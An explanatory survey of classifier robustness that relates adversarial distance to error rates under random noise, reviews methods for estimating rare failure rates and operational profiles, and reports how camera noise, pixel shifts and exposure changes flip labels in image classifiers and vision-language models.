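If a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This bound holds for any classifier and any shape of error region. The median reaches the bound when the errors fill a half-space, so for a given μ, no other shape gives a larger median distance.

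The name comes from an older result about areas: of all flat shapes with a given area, a circle has the shortest perimeter. In the Gaussian version, half-spaces gain the least probability when they expand by a fixed distance in every direction. The general form of the inequality is that at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ)

of the noisy copies lie within a distance r of an error. In the example with a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of them are within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99.6% are within 0.5. Any classifier that makes errors this often in noise must therefore have adversarial inputs close to most noisy images.

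The inequality does not prove that the original image is also close to an error. A classifier could give the right label everywhere within 5.71 of the original and the wrong label everywhere beyond. About 1% of noisy copies would fall outside this sphere, and half of all noisy copies would be within 0.17 of an error, as the inequality requires, but the original would be 5.71 from the nearest error. Real classifiers are unlikely to look like this, but only measurements can show how closely they resemble the half-space.

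### Measurements on neural networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 networks trained on ordinary images, on images with Gaussian noise, or with adversarial training, and on ImageNet networks trained with and without noise. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For a linear classifier, the distance to that error would always be 2.33 times this σ. Most of their results were close to this prediction. They plotted medians for groups of 50 images and cut off distances at 1, so the fit describes a general pattern and may be worse for individual images.

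For one CIFAR-10 image, the network mislabelled about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05, which implies an error at a distance of 0.11 from the original. PGD found one at 0.12. The researchers then averaged many of the mislabelled copies. A typical noisy copy was about 2.8 from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. Averaging cancelled most of the movement parallel to the decision boundary but kept the movement across it.

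An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula gives a distance of 0.25 for this error, and a search for that label found an error at 0.19. But a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong class may therefore be a poor basis for estimating the distance to another.

Adversarial training caused the largest departure from the line. It increased both the distance to the nearest error and the amount of noise the network could tolerate, but it increased the distance more. Using adversarial distance to predict an adversarially trained network's error rate in random noise can therefore give too low an estimate. Training on noisy images had a greater effect on noise tolerance than on distance.

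An adversarially trained MNIST network was a more extreme exception. It resisted small changes to each pixel, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had found that this network seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, treating it as either black or white. Thresholding makes the network far from linear. It removes changes too small to cross the threshold, but Gaussian noise sometimes makes larger ones.

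To compare the networks with the isoperimetric limit, Ford and colleagues made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran PGD for 200 steps from each copy. All five networks came close to the limit, at least as measured by the distances PGD found. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training moved errors further from noisy images mainly by reducing the error rate in noise, and no other kind of improvement could have moved the errors much further.

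This connection also provides a check for gradient masking, which hides adversarial inputs from attacks without removing them. The check takes little compute. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already discredited for gradient masking, including JPEG compression and random resizing. None improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. The MNIST network shows that the check can also wrongly flag a defence, because a defence can resist small changes without helping against noise.

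Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, later tested a version of the formula for more than two classes. Adding up the chances of crossing each boundary would count some noisy images more than once, so they calculated the joint probability of staying on the correct side of every boundary. They used the network's scores and gradients to estimate the distance to each boundary, then compared the predicted error rates with those from 10,000 noisy copies of each image. For a CIFAR-10 network, the predictions were accurate under weak noise and became less accurate as σ grew. They remained accurate over a wider range of σ for networks made more robust with a gradient penalty, because such networks are closer to linear around each image.

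Nobody seems to have tested the formula on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent evidence is the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, who found that adversarial training often improves robustness to random changes, and in most cases outperforms training methods designed for that purpose. This agrees with the direction of the relation but doesn't show whether the formula still holds numerically.

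### Classifiers that look stable under random noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argued that a classifier can withstand large random changes while almost every image has an adversarial input nearby, so random testing is an inefficient way to find the problem. For a flat boundary at distance d, and random changes spread evenly through a ball of radius r, they proved that the chance of an error is at most

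½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

where n is the number of input values. If d and r stay fixed, this falls exponentially as n grows. The errors then fill an exponentially small part of the ball.

The two results are consistent. With the numbers from the earlier example (d = 0.23, r = 5.54 and n = 3,072), the upper limit is about 3%, and the half-space relation gives 1%. The results differ for larger images because Sutton and colleagues fix the total length of the noise, which leaves less noise at each pixel, while Ford and colleagues fix the noise at each pixel (σ). For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, keeping d and r the same gives an error chance of no more than about 10⁻⁵⁸. Keeping d the same and σ at 0.1 raises the typical noise length to 38.8, and the error chance stays at 1%. Sensor noise affects every pixel, so fixing σ is usually the closer model of a camera.

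Sutton and colleagues found an adversarial change to each image, then tried 2,000 random changes up to two, five or ten times as large. The table gives results on test images. The networks for the first three datasets each separated only two classes, and their figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Correctly labelled images that the attack flipped | Flipped by any random change, up to 2× as long | Up to 5× | Up to 10× |
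|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 94.2% | Not tested | Not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | Not tested | Not tested | 1.4% |

The random columns cover only images that the attack had flipped, and an image counted if at least one of 2,000 random changes flipped its label. The chance that a single random change flips the label is therefore much lower than these percentages.

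For a flat boundary, noise would have to be about 24 times as long as the adversarial change to cause a 1% error rate on CIFAR-10, and about 167 times as long on ImageNet. These experiments used noise at most ten times as long as the adversarial change, so they did not reach the noise levels that Ford and colleagues studied.

Random changes caused more errors than the theorem allows for a flat boundary at the measured distance. With 2,000 random changes per image, each ten times as long as that distance, at most 0.02% of CIFAR-10 images should have flipped, but 40.57% did. A likely reason is that the attack searched only along the gradient at the original image, so it often missed closer errors. If the nearest error were at 59% of the measured distance, about one in 2,000 of these random changes would reach it. Curved boundaries could also contribute.

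Sutton and colleagues attribute the apparent stability under random noise to the margin, the gap between the data and the decision boundary. In a model where the two classes touch, typical distances to the boundary shrink as the number of input dimensions grows, at the same rate as the noise in any one direction, so random noise keeps causing errors in any number of dimensions. With a fixed margin, the noise in the direction of the boundary shrinks but the distance does not, so random errors disappear while adversarial inputs remain.

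Studies disagree on whether training on noisy images improves adversarial robustness. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement, but Sutton and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy and no significant reduction in the share of images that an attack could flip. Their different measures may explain part of the disagreement. Sutton and colleagues counted any change of Euclidean length up to 5 that flipped the classification. This is ten times the usual limit, so a network's errors could move somewhat farther from the images and the network would still count as vulnerable. Theoretical evidence also suggests that tolerance to noise is easier to achieve than adversarial robustness. For linear regression with normally distributed inputs, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows that the loss of accuracy from requiring probabilistic robustness vanishes as the number of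 inputs grows, while the loss from requiring adversarial robustness does not.

The half-space relation lets a tester estimate low error rates with fewer random samples. The tester can raise the noise until about 1% of copies fail, calculate the distance, and use it to predict the error rate at σ = 0.05 instead of waiting for an error at that level. Attacks can also supply the distance or guide the sampling. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses them to guide sampling on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

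Small errors in the adversarial distance d have a large effect on the predicted error rate. With d = 0.23 and noise of standard deviation σ = 0.05, the predicted rate is about 1 in 500,000. If the nearest error is 30% closer, as it sometimes was when Carlini and colleagues checked a strong attack against exact distances, the predicted rate is about 1 in 1,800.

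## Estimating the failure rate in expected use

Predicting how often a classifier will fail in use requires knowing how likely ordinary variation around each input is to cause an error, and how often each kind of input occurs. The half-space relation gives the probability of an error around an input if the decision boundary is flat and the noise is Gaussian. Other methods work for more general boundaries and noise.

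### Probabilistic robustness and the worst case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, define both kinds of robustness for a classifier h, an input x with the right label y, and a change δ of size at most ε:

- Worst-case robustness at x is 1 if h(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ, and 0 otherwise.
- Probabilistic robustness at x is P[h(x + δ) = y], where δ comes from a stated random distribution.

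Averaging the worst-case scores over a test set gives robust accuracy, while averaging the probabilistic scores gives the share of randomly changed inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

The two-input network from the section on proofs shows how far worst-case and probabilistic robustness can differ. Its label stays the same within 0.1 of the point (0.6, 0.4). If ε is 0.2, the label flips wherever x₂ is above 0.55 and x₁ + x₂ is above 1.1. This region covers 8.6% of the allowed square, so worst-case robustness is 0, while probabilistic robustness under uniform noise is 91.4%. The probabilistic figure depends on the noise distribution. With the same network and ε, if the noise always raised x₂ by between 0.15 and 0.2, the label would flip 69% of the time.

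A failure rate must also include inputs that the classifier gets wrong before any change. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, express this as a rough equation: reliability = generalisability × robustness. The PRBench network described earlier had an accuracy of 94.85%, and 97.64% of its correct labels survived uniform random changes of up to 0.03. It would therefore label about 92.6% of randomly changed images correctly, ignoring any errors that the changes correct. Most of the 7.4% failure rate comes from images that it misclassified before any change.

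### Plain sampling

The simplest way to estimate the failure rate is to test n random inputs and count the failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. A tester who sees no failures can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Claiming a rate below one in a million at this confidence takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

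A single failure raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then needs 4.7 million trials. For k failures, the upper bound is the value of p at which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) recommend the exact binomial test behind this formula over approximations, which can mislead when samples are small or failures are rare. They also criticise an earlier method that judged each image by the share of failures among 100 random changes. Even if none of the 100 changes causes a failure, the true rate could still be almost 3%.

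The time needed for 3 million trials depends on what counts as a trial. Noisy copies of a labelled photograph keep its label, so a program that classifies 1,000 images a second can test 3 million copies in 50 minutes. But this test bounds the failure rate only for noisy copies of that photograph. Bounding the failure rate on new photographs requires 3 million of them with correct labels, and the labelling alone would take more than 4,000 hours at five seconds each.

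### Sampling rare failures

Plain sampling wastes most of its trials when failures are rare. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. They measure how close each input is to failure by s, the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the original label. The label flips when s reaches zero. For uniform noise, the method works as follows:

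1. Draw 10,000 random changes and calculate s for each changed input.
2. Set a threshold that the worst tenth of these inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the allowed region or takes s below the threshold.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the threshold is zero.
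5. Multiply together the shares of inputs that reached each threshold.

For example, if a tenth of the inputs pass each of six thresholds and 40% of the last group pass the final one, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶ × 0.4, or 4 in 10 million. The process would never end if no change could flip the label, so it stops once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the 172, even with 10 billion samples. On an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures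 were common enough to compare the two.

Splitting can also show shifts in robustness that a yes-or-no verdict would miss. When Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, its robustness to changes of up to 0.2 also improved, but its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to worsen after about 20 passes through the training data.

As with other searches, a violation that splitting finds is definite, but an estimate of zero is weaker evidence. The method relies on scores getting gradually worse as inputs approach a failure, so it could miss a failure surrounded by inputs whose scores look safe.

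### Probability bounds from a verifier

A verifier can also bound the failure probability without sampling. A worst-case proof requires the verifier's linear lower bound on the correct label's lead over the other labels to stay above zero throughout the input region. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) instead calculates the probability that this bound is above zero when the input noise follows a known distribution. The true lead is at least as large as the bound, so the network must choose the correct label with at least that probability.

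For the two-input network with ε = 0.2, one such linear bound is

lead ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.4

The lower bound on the classification margin has a minimum of −0.3, so it can't prove that the label always holds. But under uniform noise it is above zero two-thirds of the time, which proves that the failure probability is at most one-third. The true failure probability is 8.6%, so the one-third limit is loose.

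Weng and colleagues found that the radius they could certify with 99.99% probability was larger than the radius of a worst-case proof, by up to 78.9% for small networks and up to 32.8% for large ones, with almost no extra computation. These gains require the noise to be Gaussian or to change each pixel independently within fixed limits. A probability of 99.99% allows one failure in 10,000 inputs, which for a camera taking 30 pictures a second could mean a failure every five or six minutes.

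### When nobody knows the noise distribution

All these estimates need a noise distribution, and engineers rarely know the right one. Wang and colleagues therefore take the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of possible distributions. The result can't be higher than the figure for any single distribution in the set, or lower than worst-case robustness. If the set includes every distribution, even one that always makes the most damaging change, the result equals worst-case robustness. The method therefore tells engineers more than worst-case robustness does only if the set excludes some distributions.

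They search among mixtures of a few Gaussian distributions, whose parameters can depend on the image and its label. They generate the noise at low resolution and enlarge it to fit the image, so neighbouring pixels tend to change together. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 16/255, counting only images that the network labelled correctly before the noise was added.

| How the changes were chosen | Share of labels that survived |
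|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
| Learned noise distribution | 76.29% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% |

Switching from uniform to learned noise raises the failure rate from 2.8% to 23.7%. An engineer who assumed uniform noise could therefore badly underestimate failures from smoother disturbances.

However, the 76.29% is not a guaranteed minimum, because the search must have missed more damaging distributions. Noise that can depend on both the image and its label should be able to do at least as much damage as noise that depends only on the label. But in a further test at the same ε, about 76% of labels survived the more flexible kind and only 64.88% survived the label-only kind. Wang and colleagues also present their method as a way to assess random disturbances, not as a replacement for tests against attackers.

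### Guarantees across a whole test distribution

Mu and Lim extend probabilistic robustness from single images to all the images a classifier might receive. Their measure, tower robustness, is the probability that the classifier correctly labels an image that has been drawn at random and then changed at random within ε. It equals the average probabilistic robustness of the images.

To bound it, they test whether each image's failure rate is at most κ, with an error probability of at most α for each test. If a share q of the images pass, tower robustness is at least

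(1 − κ)(q − α)/(1 + α)

They applied this to six training methods, using 10,000 test images and uniform changes of up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The best lower bound was just over 90.6%, from a method designed for probabilistic robustness. Standard adversarial training came second, at slightly above 80%.

The bound depends strongly on κ and α. If both are 0.1, even a network that passes on every image gets a bound of only 73.6%. If both are 0.01, the same network gets 97%, but the tests need many more random changes per image.

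A lower bound of 90.6% allows a failure rate of up to 9.4%, far above one in a million. More noise samples alone can't establish a rate that low, because the formula treats q as exact although it comes from a limited number of images. By the 3/n rule, even if all 10,000 images passed, up to 3 in 10,000 new images might fail. The guarantee also assumes that the test images are typical of those the classifier will receive.

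### The operational profile

Test images are often not typical, because developers tend to collect similar numbers from each class or condition. An operational profile corrects for this by giving the probability of each kind of input in use. Software engineers have used such profiles since at least the early 1990s. In the reliability model of Zhao and colleagues, the predicted failure rate is

λ = Σ pᵢλᵢ

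where pᵢ is the probability that an input comes from group i, and λᵢ is the failure rate within that group.

Suppose a road-sign classifier works in three conditions:

| Condition | Share of inputs | Failure rate | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.90 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| Glare | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| All inputs | 1.00 | | 0.000599 |

The classifier fails on about 6 inputs in 10,000. Only 1% of inputs have glare, but they account for over four-fifths of the failures. Halving the failure rate in glare would reduce the overall rate by 42%, while halving it in daylight would reduce the overall rate by less than 1%. Testing only in daylight would underestimate the overall rate by a factor of 60, and giving the three conditions equal weight would overestimate it by a factor of 28.

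The profile also reduces the number of images needed for testing. A random sample would need about 60,000 images to include 600 with glare, the main source of failures. An engineer can learn just as much about those failures by photographing 600 signs in glare, then use the profile to weight the result by how often glare occurs.

Zhao and colleagues use much smaller groups. They divide the input space into cells small enough for one label to be correct for every input in the cell, estimate each cell's probability from a dataset, and sample inputs within the cell to find its failure rate. If a cell contains data points with different labels, they count every input in it as a failure. If it contains no data, they treat the label the network predicts most often there as correct, which could hide a region where the network is consistently wrong.

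This method works well in two dimensions, with up to 250,000 cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The image tests therefore used data compressed to 8 or 16 dimensions and assessed only the most probable cells. For an MNIST network, the average failure rate of these cells was 10.7%, but weighting them by the profile reduced it to 3.7%. For a CIFAR-10 network, weighting made little difference (23.8% and 23.4%). The image results have no confidence bounds.

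### Testing for failures that users would meet

Searching everywhere for adversarial inputs is a poor use of limited resources if a few conditions cause most failures. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) supports this argument with a finding from conventional software. In some systems, about a third of the bugs were so rare that they would take 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear, so fixing one of them makes almost no difference to users.

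Zhao and colleagues therefore propose searching for "operational adversarial examples", which are adversarial inputs with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. This is stricter than requiring an image to look natural, since a perfectly natural scene may still be very rare. Their process has five steps:

1. Learn the operational profile and create a dataset that represents it.
2. Choose seeds that are both common in use and likely to have errors nearby.
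3. Search around each seed for natural-looking changes that flip the label.
4. Retrain the network on the errors found.
5. Estimate the failure rate, and return to step 2 if it is still too high.

Unlike a count of adversarial inputs, the last step gives testers a reason to stop. But the argument is only about how often failures occur, so a rare failure with severe consequences may still be worth finding.

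The proposal included no experiments. In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022), Huang, Zhao and colleagues later built and tested a method for the search. It compresses the images, estimates how common each region of the compressed space is, and ranks possible seeds by this density multiplied by a quick indicator of vulnerability. A genetic algorithm then creates many altered copies of each seed, keeps the best and recombines them. It looks first for any change that flips the label, then for one that is harder to see.

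On MNIST, the chosen seeds came from regions almost nine times as dense, on average, as those of randomly chosen seeds. Huang and colleagues then retrained networks on up to 50,000 generated inputs and tested them on new adversarial inputs around likely images. The last column of the table shows the share of these new inputs that the networks labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Source of the 50,000 inputs | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Accuracy on new adversarial inputs |
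|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 96.90% | 90.52% |
| MNIST | Profile-guided search | 98.21% | 99.12% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | PGD | 63.81% | 70.09% |
| SVHN | Profile-guided search | 80.60% | 91.26% |

On MNIST, the profile-guided search had its greatest advantage over PGD with few inputs. With 500, it reached 89.67% on the new adversarial inputs, compared with 46.27% for PGD. On SVHN, its advantage grew with the number of inputs, from less than 5 percentage points with 500 to 21 with 50,000. Part of the advantage on both datasets may come from the test, because the new inputs were chosen by criteria similar to those of the profile-guided search.

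Profile-guided retraining also raised the SVHN networks' error rate on ordinary test images from about 5% (an average accuracy of 94.86%) to 19%. Ordinary images are presumably common in use too, so the retrained networks could well fail more often overall. With 500 inputs, accuracy on ordinary images fell by only one percentage point, but accuracy on the new adversarial inputs reached just 51.15%. Huang and colleagues didn't measure failures in use, and they assumed that future inputs would resemble the training data. Their results support the search method but don't show that it lowers the failure rate in operation.

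### Errors in the profile

A failure estimate depends on an accurate usage profile, and usage records may be too small to provide one. *More Agents, More Reliable?*, a November 2026 paper on systems of language-model agents, deals with this by calculating a range instead of a single probability for each group of inputs. In the standard form of this approach, if m of M recorded inputs belong to a group, its share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight given to prior beliefs. Suppose 2 of 198 recorded road signs had glare, s is 2, and the network fails on 5% of signs with glare. The share with glare is then between 1% and 2%, so glare could contribute between 0.0005 and 0.001 to the failure rate.

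Larger records can still be unrepresentative. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that deployment records may contain little data from important groups, that privacy limits what developers can learn about individual users, and that people may give feedback selectively. It cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A single failure rate for the model would poorly describe users who ask these two kinds of questions in very different proportions. If nine-tenths of a user's questions were of the first kind, about 87% of the answers would be correct, compared with about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

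Profiles also shift after release. If low winter sun raised the share of road signs with glare from 1% to 3%, and the daylight share fell by the same amount, the predicted failure rate would rise from 0.0006 to 0.0016, even though the classifier had not changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest updating the profile from live data and using statistical tests to detect sudden changes. This doesn't require labels for the new inputs, but it only updates the shares. If glare also became stronger, the failure rate for signs with glare would need to be measured again.

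### Correlated inputs

The 3/n rule assumes independent trials, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 3 million in about 28 hours. If each scene lasts ten seconds and its frames all succeed or fail together, those pictures amount to only 10,000 independent trials. A run without failures then gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times higher than the one in a million that 3 million independent trials would give.

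Partial correlation also matters. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of frames in each scene and ρ is the correlation between their failures. With 300 frames per scene and a correlation of only 0.1, 3 million frames are worth about 97,000 independent ones. Testers therefore learn more from new scenes than from longer recordings of the same ones.

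Zhao and colleagues also assume in their reliability model that successive inputs are independent, and that errors in the estimates for different cells are unrelated. They concede that the second assumption is hard to justify. If one mistake, such as a poor estimate of how common glare is, affects many cells, the errors won't cancel out and the calculated uncertainty will be too small.

### Attackers

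An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a change that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring as noise can cause a failure every time an attacker makes it. Zhao and colleagues exclude malicious inputs from their search because a probability distribution is a poor model of what attackers will do. Webb and colleagues likewise accept that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than the failure probability when the attacker is capable.

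The failure rate therefore needs a separate term for attacks. If a is the share of inputs that come from attackers and r is the share of attacks that succeed, the total failure rate is (1 − a)λ + ar. In the road-sign example, if one input in 1,000 came from an attacker and 90% of attacks succeeded, attacks would add 0.0009 to the failure rate, more than all the chance failures together. Random testing can estimate λ but not a or r.

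## Measuring misclassification under ordinary variation

Goodfellow wrote that adversarial examples are "very unlikely to occur naturally". He still thought they mattered, partly because training a network to resist them had reduced its error rate on unaltered test images. Later measurements mostly support him for changes within the usual perturbation budget. But everyday changes that exceed the budget, such as moving the camera by a pixel or altering the exposure, change the network's label fairly often, even though people may hardly notice them.

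Published misclassification rates under ordinary variation range from about 2% to more than 70%, largely because researchers use different denominators. Some count single random changes, some count images that fail under the worst of many changes, and the highest figure counts only images that the classifier already got wrong.

### Errors that a tiny change would correct

Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *Facial Attributes*, reversed the usual search by starting from faces that a network had misclassified and looking for an imperceptible change that would correct the label. If they found one, they called the original a "natural adversarial" image. They reported that nearly 73% of misclassified training images qualified.

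The experiment used 1,000 faces and 40 yes-or-no attributes, such as "young" or "wearing lipstick", which gave 40,000 decisions. The networks got 3,790 of these wrong, and the search corrected 2,753 of the errors (72.6% of the errors, or 6.9% of all decisions). It also flipped 36.6% of the decisions the networks had originally made correctly.

The experiment does not show that ordinary variation had flipped any of these labels, because none of the photographs was correctly labelled at the start. The only small change was the correction, which an algorithm chose.

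The 73% may consist largely of borderline cases. Suppose a scale sorts parcels into those above and below 1 kg, and its readings are accurate to within 5 grams. It can missort only parcels within 5 grams of the limit, so a change of 5 grams would correct every error. Its "natural adversarial" rate would be 100%, even if it missorted only one parcel in a thousand. Some of the facial attributes also lack a clear dividing line. The search could flip the classification of most images for "big nose" and "young", but of none for "wearing necklace".

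More training did not remove all these errors. After two passes through the training data, the networks had made 2,918 errors that a tiny change could correct. When training ended, 1,639 of them were still errors of this kind.

### Camera noise

A more direct test is to film a motionless object with a fixed camera, so that the frames differ only in camera noise. Researchers did this with a microscope slide of diatoms, a type of algae, and a detector trained to identify them. The detector gave the wrong class in 33 of 90 frames, or 37%. (The published rate of 63% does not match this count.) The average Euclidean distance between the wrongly classified frames and the first frame was 6.8. A search could flip the label with smaller changes, as expected from the half-space relation.

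The researchers then filmed a pen with a webcam and classified the frames with a standard ImageNet network. It labelled 60 of the 100 frames "revolver", although the frames looked identical. With a second camera, the network mislabelled nearly half the frames.

These experiments show that camera noise alone can flip a label, but not how often it does, because the scenes weren't chosen at random. The researchers moved the pen around until the label began to flicker, and only then recorded the 100 frames. Estimating the frequency would require knowing how many positions they tried first, or filming objects in randomly chosen positions.

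### Neighbouring video frames

Neighbouring video frames differ in small ways that nobody designed. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, took frames from YouTube videos and checked how often a network that labelled one frame correctly also labelled its neighbours correctly. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) reports that the best classifiers lost about 3% accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. The neighbours were not selected for difficulty, so this loss is close to a misclassification rate for ordinary variation. But nobody had checked that the frames still looked alike, and some of the loss may come from fast movement that blurred or hid the object.

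Shankar and colleagues had people compare each frame with its neighbours and discard pairs that looked different or had the wrong label. This removed about 19% of the pairs and left 3,139 sets, with a median of 20 similar frames per set. They counted a set as correct only if the classifier labelled every frame in it correctly. Across 45 classifiers, the median accuracy dropped by 16 percentage points on one dataset and 10 on the other.

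These drops are much larger than 3% because they reflect the worst frame in each set. For example, a ResNet-152 network further trained on video frames labelled 84.8% of the original frames correctly, but labelled every frame correctly in only 70.2% of the sets. It therefore failed on at least one neighbouring frame in about 17% of the sets whose original frame it had labelled correctly. The published drop is consistent with a failure rate per frame of about 0.9%, if only one of 20 frames failed in each of those sets, or about 17%, if all the neighbours failed together.

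### One-pixel shifts and small rotations

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, shifted 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures by one pixel. They applied the same kind of shift to every image rather than searching for a damaging one. When they shrank each picture and put it in a black frame, the shift changed up to about 30% of the predicted labels. With ordinary crops, which resemble the images used in training, it changed 5% to 14%, depending on the network.

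This happens because many networks save computation by keeping only some of the values a layer produces. Suppose one unit responds only when a dog's eye is exactly at the centre of its view, and the next layer keeps only even-numbered positions. That layer keeps the response when the eye is at position 10, but discards it if the picture moves by one pixel and the response moves to position 11. Networks discard values this way several times, so most shifts change what reaches the last layer.

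Gu and colleagues objected that the black frame itself makes the pictures very different from the training images. In their own tests, which only moved the crop, more accurate networks were also more stable.

Shifman and Weiss repeated the test with more recent networks in *Lost in Translation* (2024). They moved the crop within a larger picture so that one column of pixels left the view and a new one entered, as happens when a camera turns slightly. They also compared random shifts with the most damaging shift for each image. The table shows how often the label changed, whether or not the original label was correct.

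| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Random one-pixel shift | Worst one-pixel shift | Random nine-pixel shift | Worst nine-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 5.50% | 13.55% | 8.40% | 30.22% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% | 2.08% | 5.65% | 3.67% | 14.35% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% | 2.40% | 6.55% | 4.13% | 15.84% |

The paper's best-known figure, about 40%, is the share of images for which a one-pixel shift changed which other picture of the same class the network ranked as most similar. That matters for image search, but it is not a rate of wrong labels.

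Shifman and Weiss also found a simple remedy in choosing the crop by a fixed rule based on the picture's content, so that slightly shifted versions of the same picture usually produce the same crop. For DINOv2, this reduced label changes under the worst one-pixel shift to about 1.2% and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Choosing the worst change for each image makes an even greater difference when the allowed changes are larger. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width or height. Random changes reduced accuracy by up to 30%. Using the worst of 775 combinations of rotation and shift for each image reduced it from 76% to 31% on ImageNet and from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10. A camera might well tilt at random, but only an attacker would choose the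 worst combination for each image.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, show similar instability. Two studies tested them on slightly shifted images. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) used two commercial models and 560 images from NaturalBench, a collection of questions chosen because models find them hard. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model and about 14,000 images from a broader benchmark.

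| Model | Single shifts that changed the answer | Images whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.2% | 16.8% |

The shifts were cyclic, so columns pushed off one edge reappeared at the other, which doesn't happen with a camera. Both papers also give much higher totals, such as 93% of images for GPT-4o, but these include pictures with added text instructions on what to answer, which is closer to an attack than to ordinary variation.

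Comparing the two columns shows that the flips are concentrated in a minority of images. Rosenfeld and colleagues tried eight sideways shifts per image. If each shift had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer on every image, about half the images would have flipped at least once, but only 19% did. They also found that models are right more often on images where shifting doesn't change the answer. An operator could therefore run a model on a few shifted copies of an image and treat disagreement between its answers as a warning.

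Measuring only accuracy would hide most of these flips. In the tests by Wani and colleagues, shifts turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. The number of right answers fell by only 76, although 1,312 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Ordinary variation also affects more capable models. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) changed the exposure of pictures accompanying physics questions by the equivalent of 37–57% more light or 27–36% less. They tried 15 random exposures per question and counted the question if any of them changed the answer.

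| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Questions whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% |

For GPT-5.5, the chance that a single exposure change flips an answer could be from about 0.6% (9.6% divided by 15) to 9.6%. Jung and colleagues made the models' output deterministic only where possible, so some of the commercial models' flips may be random variation that would also occur with two copies of the same picture.

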